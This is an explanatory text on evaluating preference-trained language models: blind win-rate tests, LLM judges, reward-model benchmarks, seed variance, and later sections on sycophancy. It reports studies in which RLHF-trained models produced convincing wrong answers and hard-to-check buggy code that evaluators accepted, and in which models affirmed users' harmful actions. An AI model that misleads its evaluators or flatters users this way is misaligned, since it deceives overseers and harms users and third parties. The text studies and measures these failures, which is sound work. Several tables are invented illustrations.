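Raters should see the two answers without model names, in the same format and in random order. If raters favour the answer on the left and the candidate always appears there, it gets an advantage unrelated to quality. Random order turns this bias into noise. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes in six days. They assigned visitors at random, paired the models equally often, and revealed the names only after each vote.

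Raters also need to be able to call a tie. The win rate is then:

W = (wins + ½ · ties) / all comparisons

Leaving ties out can make a small difference look large. If the candidate wins 100 comparisons, loses 50 and ties 850, its win rate is 52.5% when each tie counts as half a win, but 67% when ties are left out.

The standard error comes from scoring each comparison 1, ½ or 0 and dividing the variance of the scores, s², by their number n:

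SE = √(s² / n)

If a model has 520 wins, 160 ties and 320 losses in 1,000 comparisons, its win rate is 60%, counting each tie as half a win. The variance per comparison is 0.20 and the standard error of the win rate is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points.

This interval is too narrow if the comparisons are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons come from 250 prompts, each judged by four people, with 20 raters doing 50 comparisons each. If the candidate misunderstood a prompt, all four people who judged it will probably vote against it. A rater who likes short answers will apply that taste 50 times. For groups of m comparisons, the variance grows by a factor of:

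1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two scores in the same group. If ρ is 0.3 within prompts, the factor is 1.9. If it is only 0.05 within raters, the factor is still 3.45, because each rater made so many comparisons. To allow for both, add the two variances and subtract the ordinary one, which would otherwise count twice:

V = V_prompt + V_rater − V_independent

In squared percentage points, the variance is 3.8 + 6.9 − 2.0 = 8.7, so the standard error is 2.9 points and the interval is about ±5.8, twice as wide as before. Giving the same 20 people more prompts would hardly reduce the part of the variance that comes from raters. With so few raters, even this interval is slightly too narrow, so it is better to recruit more people and give each fewer comparisons.

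### Answers of equal length

People often prefer longer answers, and preference optimisation often makes answers longer. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post about the same project as the paper by Frick and colleagues, reports that a baseline that favours the longer answer matched people's choices on 59.8% of hard prompts, and that several reward models did worse.

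The following invented results show how length can affect a win rate.

| Candidate's answer compared with the incumbent's | Comparisons | Candidate's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 600 | 64% |
| About equal | 300 | 51% |
| Shorter | 100 | 43% |
| All | 1,000 | 58% |

The candidate wins 58% of comparisons overall but only 51% of those with answers of equal length, so most of its lead is associated with differences in length. The 51% is based on 300 comparisons, so it is uncertain by nearly six points either way.

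Looking only at answers of equal length discards most of the data, and the prompts that produce such pairs may be unusual. A regression uses all of the data:

log(P(win) / P(loss)) = a + b · (difference in length)

Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. The same statistical model can include other features of style, such as the number of headings and lists.

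Extra length can be useful even when the adjusted win rate is low. A longer answer may contain a warning or a worked example that the user needed, and the adjustment removes the credit for that too. The developer should therefore report both the adjusted and unadjusted win rates. The developer can also ask the incumbent to write answers as long as the candidate's and repeat the comparison. If the candidate's lead disappears, changing the incumbent's instructions would have achieved as much as the training.

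### When a language model can stand in for people

An LLM judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers in place of a human rater. It can judge thousands of pairs in an hour, but it often favours the answer in a particular position and tends to favour longer answers. It also favours text from its own model family, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts deals with the position bias but not the other two biases.

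LMArena found that judges built on models from 2024 agreed with people on 63% to 69% of pairs from hard prompts. Newer judges may do better, but agreement cannot get very high, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The same judges ranked 20 well-known models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.97. But such a ranking averages over many pairs, and some of the models were much further apart in quality than a candidate and an incumbent usually are.

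Agreement also varies by task. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a judge based on Claude 3.5 picked the correct one 86% of the time in mathematics but only 54% of the time on programming problems. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For code, running the program is a better test than either kind of judge.

Whether the judge's mistakes favour one model matters most for a win rate. Suppose people prefer the candidate's answer in 60% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them 68% of the time, whichever answer they preferred. The judge will then pick the candidate in 0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.32, or about 54% of pairs. Random mistakes like these pull the result towards 50%. If the candidate has learned a style that the judge overrates, the result can be too high.

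A sample of human labels can measure this error. Suppose a judge prefers the candidate in 60% of 10,000 pairs. People label a random 500 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. On those 500, the judge prefers the candidate 61% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge is six points too favourable, so the corrected estimate is:

60% + (55% − 61%) = 54%

The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it does not give the precision of 10,000 human labels. Its variance has two parts:

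V = Var(judge) / 10,000 + Var(judge − people) / 500

Suppose the judge and people disagree on 30% of the labelled pairs. The second part then dominates, and the 95% interval is 54% ± 4.9 points. The 500 human labels alone give 55% ± 4.4 points, so the correction makes this estimate less precise. At win rates near 50%, the correction improves precision only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer than about a quarter of pairs. None of the judges in LMArena's comparison had a disagreement rate that low on hard prompts.

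A better method gives the judge less weight. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human result and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's figures for the full set and the sample:

55% + 0.4 × (60% − 61%) = 54.6%

The best fraction depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's, and in this example it is about 0.4. Using it narrows the interval to ±4.0 points, about what 580 human labels would give, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 80 extra human labels. If the judge agreed with people on 90% of pairs, the full correction would give ±2.9 points, about what 1,140 human labels would give.

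An LLM judge is useful for comparing many versions cheaply during development and for finding groups of prompts where the candidate does badly. In the final comparison, it can replace human raters only to the extent that a sample of human ratings supports its judgements. Each candidate needs a new sample, because further training of the model may change which mistakes the judge makes.

### How well reward-model benchmarks predict the result

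Human comparisons are expensive, so developers would like to know before training whether a reward model will produce a good language model. To estimate this, they use benchmarks that measure how often the reward model picks the better of two existing answers.

Frick and colleagues tested whether such measurements predict what people prefer after training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the chosen one and another answer became the rejected one. The team then used DPO to train nine copies of Llama, each on the comparisons from one reward model, and entered all nine in the blind arena test.

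| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
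| Nemotron-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The best result was 38 points above the starting model, equal to a win rate of about 55%. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable gain, and the largest of them came last. All nine were popular models that had done well on RewardBench, the benchmark most developers used at the time. Among the nine, a higher RewardBench score tended to go with a worse result.

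Frick and colleagues' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, did better. It contains 16,038 human choices from the arena and 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check. Accuracy on the human choices best predicted the arena scores, and the benchmark's evaluations reached a correlation of 0.77 with them. A reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted those scores better than its average did, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. How well it ranked whole language models had almost no predictive value.

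With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The prediction was also easier than it would be elsewhere, because the same arena supplied the benchmark's human choices, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts, and the final votes. Some of the researchers had built the two Athene models that finished first. The experiment used only one starting model and one training method, DPO.

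Other experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well than those of best-of-n. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies for it. For each proxy, they measured the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy, as a share of the gain from optimising against the gold reward itself. A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

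*RewardBench 2* found a sharper contrast between best-of-16 sampling and PPO. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. In 17 PPO runs, the scores only helped to identify weak reward models. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same performance after training. Some of the highest-scoring ones did not improve the language model because they had a different base model from it. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to apply a good reward model's training method to their own base model, rather than use the finished reward model.

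Newer research proposes other ways to score reward models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training and may even help. Versions of accuracy that account for this usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the relationship was sometimes still weak. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing, and counts a choice as correct only if the reasons are also sound. On one dataset, this measure had a correlation of 0.947 with performance after RLHF, while the accuracy of the choices alone was a weak predictor. The paper introduced this measure itself, so independent tests are needed. For now, benchmarks can help a developer reject poor reward models before an expensive run, but they cannot replace a comparison of the trained models.

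### Showing that the training caused the change

A candidate may beat its starting model because of the new reward signal, extra training of any kind, or a lucky run. To repeat the success or fix a failure, the developer needs to know which.

When testing two reward models, the developer should compare saved versions of the language models trained with them at the same KL divergence from the starting model. In an invented example, after 1,000 training steps the win rate is 60% with reward model A and 57% with reward model B. But A's run has reached a KL of 20 and B's only 8, and A's win rate was 55% when its KL was 8. B gave a higher win rate for the same amount of change, and it may overtake A with longer training.

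If training combines several reward signals, each signal needs its own training run. Suppose training on helpfulness alone gives a 57% win rate against the starting model, training on factual accuracy alone gives 54%, and training on both gives 58%. The accuracy signal adds four points over an even 50% by itself, but only one point once the helpfulness signal is present. A developer who tested only the combination would not know that the helpfulness signal accounts for most of the gain.

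A run with the same data but shuffled labels shows what training does without any useful signal. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) included this control in an experiment on giving models credit for individual steps of a task, which is not preference training. The tested method scored 2.3 points below its shuffled control. But with three runs per method, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 7.8 points, and for some comparisons 36.4 points, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

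Training runs with identical settings still differ because the random seed changes the order of the data and the answers that the model samples. Confidence intervals for a win rate do not cover this variation, since they treat the trained model as fixed. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a method for training on written grading criteria, resamples 300 test prompts to obtain confidence intervals and also repeats the training with three seeds. All three repeats ended with a win rate of 45.0% against answers from GPT-4.1, while the main run had reached 47%. This gap suggests that results can vary by at least two points, even though the three repeats agreed.

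Verma gives a formula for the number of seeds that each method needs:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² · 2σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed, and Δ is the difference to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two z values add up to 2.8. If σ is five points, detecting a difference of five points takes 16 seeds per method, three points takes 44, and two points takes about 99. Most developers can't afford to train a large model that many times, but they can repeat the experiment on a smaller one or limit their claim to the model they tested.

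One of Verma's results, from reinforcement learning on mathematics rather than preference training, shows how much these details matter. Verma trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. With reasoning mode on, the share of correct answers fell from 0.458 to 0.222.

| Model | Training | AIME score | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
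| 14B | none | 0.458 | ±0.025 | 4 |
| 14B | reinforcement learning, all weights | 0.222 | ±0.033 | 3 |
| 14B | reinforcement learning, small add-on (LoRA) | 0.467 | ±0.025 | 4 |
| 14B | imitation of a stronger model | 0.475 | ±0.062 | 4 |
| 32B | reinforcement learning, small add-on (LoRA) | 0.525 | ±0.025 | 4 |

Only the model with all its weights retrained declined by more than its confidence interval. The other two 14B models were statistically indistinguishable from the untrained one. The 32B model scored higher, but it was larger to begin with.

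With reasoning mode off, the model that had declined appeared to improve, from 0.100 to 0.267. A developer who ran only that test would have reported a gain and missed the decline. The two tests measure different abilities, so a result means little without the settings that produced it.

Verma thinks that retraining all the weights damaged parts of the model that reasoning mode depends on and that the small add-on cannot change. This is plausible, but the runs also differed in numerical precision and length, and Verma says they did not isolate one factor. The untrained model has no training seed, so its four seeds must be repeated evaluations of the same model, and the other models' seeds may be too. If so, the result is strong evidence that this particular model lost ability. To show that retraining all the weights generally causes such a loss, Verma would need several training runs of each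 kind with everything else kept the same.

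## When people approve of answers that do not serve them

A model can win a fair, blind comparison because its answers are more useful or because they are longer and more flattering, and the win rate alone cannot distinguish these causes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a large comparison with human raters and also measured how training had changed the answers, which helps to explain what people liked about them.

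### A blind test with 530 people

For a public dataset called PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models in 2023. Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two ways. A pooled model learned from everyone's ratings through ordinary DPO. A personalised model also learned a short code for each person, which it received with that person's prompts. They compared these with two models that did not have this training. The base model was the original Llama, and the prompted model received a written description of the user with each prompt. Meta had already trained the base model with preference optimisation, so the experiment measured the effect of a further round.

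In September 2025, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, returned for the test. Each had four rounds of conversation: on any topic, on their values, on a controversial subject and on their emotional wellbeing. The 2023 study had no round on emotional wellbeing, so that round tested whether the improvement carried over to a new subject. In each round, participants wrote a prompt, saw the four models' unnamed answers in random positions, and picked the best. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

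| Model | Picked after the opening answer | Rating against the base model | Weekly price against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

These results imply that people would choose the personalised model over the base model about 59% of the time, and the pooled model over the base model about 57% of the time. The difference between the two was borderline statistically significant, so most of the gain came from training on many people's ratings and little from adapting to each person. The fine-tuned models' advantage was not detectably smaller in conversations about emotional wellbeing.

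The test used new prompts, but all 530 raters had supplied some of the training data, because a personalised model can only be tested on people whose preferences it has learned. They had done so two years earlier, and each had contributed a small share of the pooled data. Even so, a test with new raters would give stronger evidence about how other people would choose.

### What people rewarded

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy covered agreeing too much, giving unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant behaving like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant concrete content that fitted the user's situation, and opinionatedness meant taking clear positions.

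The two fine-tuned models wrote 297 more characters per conversation than the base and prompted models. They scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, 0.46 higher on specificity and 0.11 lower on opinionatedness. These figures overstate the change from the base model, because the comparison includes the prompted model, which wrote the shortest answers and scored lowest on the three traits that rose. In their opening answers, for example, the fine-tuned models wrote an average of 71 more characters than the other two, but only 49 more than the base model.

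The study also estimated how strongly each trait correlated with a conversation's rating, with the other traits and length held constant. Multiplying each estimate by the change in that trait gives a rough estimate of how much the trait contributed to the fine-tuned models' lead.

| Trait | Change | Rating points per unit | Rating points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
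| Length, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The fine-tuned models' ratings were on average 6.9 points above those of the other two. By this calculation, about a third of the lead came from specificity, which most users would call an improvement, and about a quarter from sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Opinionatedness had no detectable effect. The calculation treats associations as causes, which may be wrong. Users and models influenced each other, and a more sycophantic message from either tended to precede a more sycophantic message from the other, so someone who already liked a model may have drawn warmer answers from it.

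Adjusting for length removes part of the advantage, and how much depends on the measure.

| Result against the base model | Personalised | Adjusted for length | Pooled | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +5.78 | +3.26 | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Odds of being picked after the opening answer | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Odds of being ranked best at the end | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |

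More than half of the rating advantage remains after the adjustment for both models. But after the opening answer, the pooled model's odds of 1.02 amount to a win rate of about 50.5%, which is indistinguishable from no advantage. The opening answers give the cleaner test because the models wrote them before the participant could react. Over a whole conversation, people may talk longer with a model they like, in which case the adjustment removes some genuine preference.

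### Simulated raters have the same tastes

Many research groups test personalised models on simulated users because studies with hundreds of returning participants are expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the participant's profile and the participant's own description of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read transcripts of the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, GPT-4o talked to the models itself before ranking them.

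When the simulator read the real transcripts, its estimates of the four models' overall strength had a 0.99 correlation with people's, although it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one. A high correlation is easy to get with only four models when two are clearly better than the others. For individuals, the simulator identified the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time, so the simulator's improvement over chance was about a third of theirs. When it held its own conversations, its accuracy fell to 32.3%.

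The order of the answers also affected the simulator far more than it affected people. With real transcripts, the simulator ranked the model in the first position best in 33.8% of rounds and the model in the last position best in 15.0%. With its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%.

Simulated raters rewarded sycophancy and length about as much as people did. A developer who replaced people with this simulator would have kept the preference for flattery and lost most of the information about individuals. The simulated conversations also differed from real ones. GPT-4o avoided subjects such as abortion, wrote polished messages and agreed with the models far more readily than people did, and the models behaved more sycophantically in response. GPT-4o is an old model and the study used a simple form of role-play, so a better simulator might avoid some of these faults.

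### Wrong answers that looked right

Flattery is easy to notice if someone looks for it, but a convincing mistake is harder to detect, and raters who approve of one usually don't know they were wrong. In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

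In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. Each group judged answers that models gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each answer.

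The language models had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked code. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

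| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed the share of correct answers, but after it evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the wrong reading answers, compared with the half they would have accepted by tossing a coin. They were still careful. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator had written. In one example, the trained model's wrong program passed all of the evaluator's tests but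 only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's wrong program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems with the training for the reading task in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut each passage to about 482 tokens, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that the shortened passages lacked the information needed for 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same option in about 98% of its answers.

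They then ran the training with the full passages, a newer Llama model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% at the end of the original experiment. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for much of the improvement. They repeated only the version with Chatbot Arena preferences and did not rerun the human study. The programming task had similar but milder problems, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short. They would be somewhat surprised if the shortened descriptions explained most of the effect there.

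*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the criticism, includes a reply from the original team. They say that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This fairly describes some real supervision, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

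The reading results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. They show what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts, as when a user asks about a document too long for a rater to read. The findings about the evaluators do not depend on how the models learned to write as they did. People with time, tools and a bonus for being right accepted many more wrong answers from one model than from another, and their approval ratings did not reflect the difference.

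### Affirmation and its effect on other people

In the experiments with passages and programs, researchers could compare people's approval with a correct answer. They can't do this for advice about a quarrel, where much of the harm from bad advice may fall on the other person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of case in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They use the term social sycophancy for affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

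They measured it as the share of answers that explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, out of all answers that explicitly affirmed or rejected it. An LLM judge sorted the answers. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On general requests for advice, the models affirmed the action about 48 percentage points more often than people, whose rate was 39%. The models also affirmed the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. For statements that described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the rate was 47%.

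The rates for general advice and harmful actions are easy to misread because they leave out answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, the rates were based on 885 of 3,027 answers to requests for advice and 1,432 of 6,560 answers about harmful actions. A model that affirmed 47% of the harmful actions on which it took a side may have affirmed only about one in ten of all the harmful actions.

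Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how affirmation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute posted on Reddit, where the community had blamed the person who posted it, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a critical model over eight turns. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

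| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The changes are differences between participants who read affirming replies and those who read critical ones. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. Neither a neutral tone nor labelling the reply as coming from an AI reduced the effect on these judgements.

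Participants nevertheless preferred the affirming replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming model more, and in two of the experiments were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. A preference test with these people would have favoured the model that made them less willing to apologise. Many described the affirming models as objective, fair or honest, so they did not knowingly choose flattery over criticism.

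The experiments had no neutral reply because participants often read attempts at neutrality as approval. They therefore show the difference between the effects of affirmation and criticism, but not how much of that difference came from affirmation. It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, and participants who had done nothing wrong had no reason to apologise. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because outsiders had already judged them. All the ratings came straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether people later made up. The experiments also did not compare models before and after preference optimisation. They show the effect of a trait that such training can strengthen, as it did in the study by Kirk and colleagues.

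### Are users' choices the best evidence of value?

These findings bear on a dispute about what a preference test measures. On one view, an informed adult's choice is the best evidence of what is good for that adult, because users know their own aims and circumstances better than a rater or developer who overrules them. To call an answer sycophantic, someone has to decide that its agreement is excessive or its praise unwarranted. GPT-5.4 gave consistent scores when it graded the same conversation again, but that doesn't show that users would accept its standard for flattery. Someone talking about a bad week may want the warmth that a grader counts as relationship-seeking.

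Kirk and colleagues' results give this view some support. Specificity predicted ratings much better than flattery did. After two years, 92% of participants still agreed with their own written description of how an AI should behave. They also found methods that learn from a user's explicit choices more acceptable than methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history, with average scores of 74 and 53.

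On the opposing view, a person's choice is evidence only about what they could see when they made it. The programming students could not see the bugs, and the people who called an affirming model objective did not see the flattery. A preference formed in a few minutes also cannot reflect effects that take months, such as growing reliance on a model for reassurance. And when someone asks a model about a quarrel, nobody asks the other person in it which answer they prefer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may prefer a model in the short term that serves them badly over months and years of use. Their experiment did not follow anyone for that long, so their data neither confirm nor rule this out.

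Much of the disagreement depends on the word "informed", and a developer can test that part by telling people what was wrong with an answer and what followed from it. If they still prefer the answer, their approval is good evidence that it served them. If they change their minds, they had overrated it by their own standards. Preference tests can't settle how much harm to others should count, because a fully informed user may still want the cruel message.

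### Tasks with checkable answers

Where the right answer is known, a developer can separate approval from correctness. Suppose a model is right in a share c of cases, and people approve of a share T of its right answers and a share F of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then:

A = c·T + (1 − c)·F

The following invented models show how the same rise in approval can come about in two ways.

| Model | Correct (c) | Right answers approved (T) | Wrong answers approved (F) | Approval (A) |
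|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Candidate A | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Candidate B | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Candidate A is right more often, while candidate B is better at getting wrong answers accepted. Raters must judge the answers without the answer key, under the same conditions as in the preference test. To compare F fairly, the developer should use questions that both models got wrong, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues did. Otherwise, the more accurate model's remaining mistakes may come from harder questions, where any mistake is hard to spot.

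The study took 150 hours of human work and paid up to $9 per programming judgement. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in F from 40% to 60% requires about 95 wrong answers per model. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% requires about 1,530. A model that is right 80% of the time has to answer about 7,650 questions to produce that many wrong answers. The main weakness is the narrow range of subjects. A developer can check arithmetic, code and questions about a text, but a low F on these is weak evidence about how persuasive the model's bad advice is on careers or marriages.

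### Expert review with time and tools

Specialists can check some answers that have no answer key. A doctor can look up the doses in medical advice, and a lawyer can read the cases that a memo cites. The developer takes a random sample of pairs from the preference test, removes the model names, and gives specialists enough time and tools to verify each claim. The developer then measures the difference between the win rate among ordinary raters and the win rate among specialists on the same pairs.

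In an invented example, ordinary raters prefer the candidate in 60% of 300 pairs and specialists prefer it in 52%. The gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval of about ±6 points if the two groups disagree on 30% of pairs. Specialists who spend half an hour on each pair need 150 hours, while raters who spend three minutes need 15. The developer can reduce the specialists' time by sampling more heavily from subjects where mistakes do the most damage, then weighting the results to match the original mix of prompts.

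Specialists have their own tastes and may reward thoroughness the user did not want. They can also be misled, and time alone does not prevent this, as the programming students showed. The developer can therefore show the specialists' findings to the original raters and let them choose again. If raters keep their choice after learning of a mistake, the mistake may not matter to them. If most switch, the original win rate was too high. The second choice is also biased, since some people defer to experts and others defend their first choice.

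### Matched prompts with opposite opinions

Agreement with the user is hard to judge from one conversation, because the user may be right. A matched pair of prompts solves this by asking the same question twice with opposite opinions. One user says they are keen on a plan to open a café, the other says they are against it, and every fact about the plan is the same. The shift in the model's position measures how much it follows the user:

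S = P(supports the plan | user likes it) − P(supports the plan | user dislikes it)

Suppose the incumbent supports the plan 70% of the time when the user likes it and 45% when the user does not, so S is 25 points. The candidate's figures are 80% and 35%, so S is 45 points. Both models support the plan 57.5% of the time on average, so a test that never varied the user's opinion would miss the difference.

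The same method works for quarrels. The developer writes up each dispute from both people's sides, with the same facts, and counts how often the model tells both that they were right and the other was wrong. These verdicts contradict each other, so the developer does not have to decide who was at fault, which was the main uncertainty about the real conflicts in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

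A program can run thousands of such pairs in a few hours, so this is the cheapest of the measures and a good way to fill in the sycophancy row of the evaluation vector. Most of the work is writing pairs that differ only in the opinion and checking a sample of the LLM judge's verdicts by hand. A low S is not enough on its own, because a model that praises every plan, whatever the user thinks of it, has an S of zero. Zero is also not always the right target, because the user's opinion can be relevant to the answer. For example, a user who dislikes early mornings has a good reason not to open a café. The test also misses flattery that leaves the model's position unchanged, such as praise for the question.

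### Delayed ratings and later outcomes

Some effects appear only after the conversation. A developer can randomly assign users to the incumbent or the candidate, ask for a rating immediately, and ask two weeks later whether the advice helped. The second questionnaire should also cover events, such as whether the program is still running or whether the user has spoken to the person they argued with. If the candidate leads at first but not after two weeks, the early approval was a poor guide to whether the advice helped. If the lead holds, the result supports those who trust users' choices.

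Measuring later outcomes may delay a release while the developer waits for users' answers. It also requires a large sample, because these outcomes have many causes besides the model. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of users who made up with the other person takes about 1,560 replies for each model. If 60% of users reply, the developer has to recruit 2,600 users for each model.

People who do not reply can also distort the result. Suppose 60% of users reply and 70% of those are satisfied. The share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere from 42%, if everyone who did not reply was dissatisfied, to 82%, if they were all satisfied. The comparison between the two models may still be fair if similar numbers of users do not reply, for similar reasons, with both. It becomes unreliable if the candidate's unhappy users are less likely to reply than the other model's.

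Usage data are easier to collect but harder to interpret. People may return to a model because it solved their problem or because they have come to need its reassurance. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, behaviour such as which model people spoke to first matched the favourite indicated by their stated preferences in only about 30% to 39% of cases, so usage cannot simply replace stated preferences as a measure.

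Delayed ratings can also repeat the original mistake. If a model persuades someone not to apologise, that person may still feel in the right two weeks later and rate the advice as excellent. To learn what happened to the other person in the quarrel, the developer would have to ask them. This requires both people's consent, and those who agree are probably the ones whose quarrels went best.

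## Choosing metrics for safety, honesty and capability

Preference tests miss damage that raters can't see in the answers they compare, so other metrics in the evaluation have to detect it. The best guide to choosing those metrics is the damage preference training has caused before. For each one, a developer should be able to explain how rewarding a model for pleasing raters could worsen the score.

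### Capability and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the abilities that InstructGPT lost as a side effect of learning to follow instructions. These included reading comprehension, translation and choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (measured by the HellaSwag test). The reward depended little on these abilities. Of the user prompts used to train the reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and only 2.6% asked a question about a supplied text. Training could therefore weaken reading comprehension with almost no effect on the reward.

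The extra training on ordinary text that limited these losses adds a term to the RLHF objective:

γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage from the text GPT-3 was first trained on, and γ is the weight of the new term. The term falls if the model gets worse at predicting these passages. Adding it raised HellaSwag scores above GPT-3's, and reduced but did not eliminate the losses in reading and translation.

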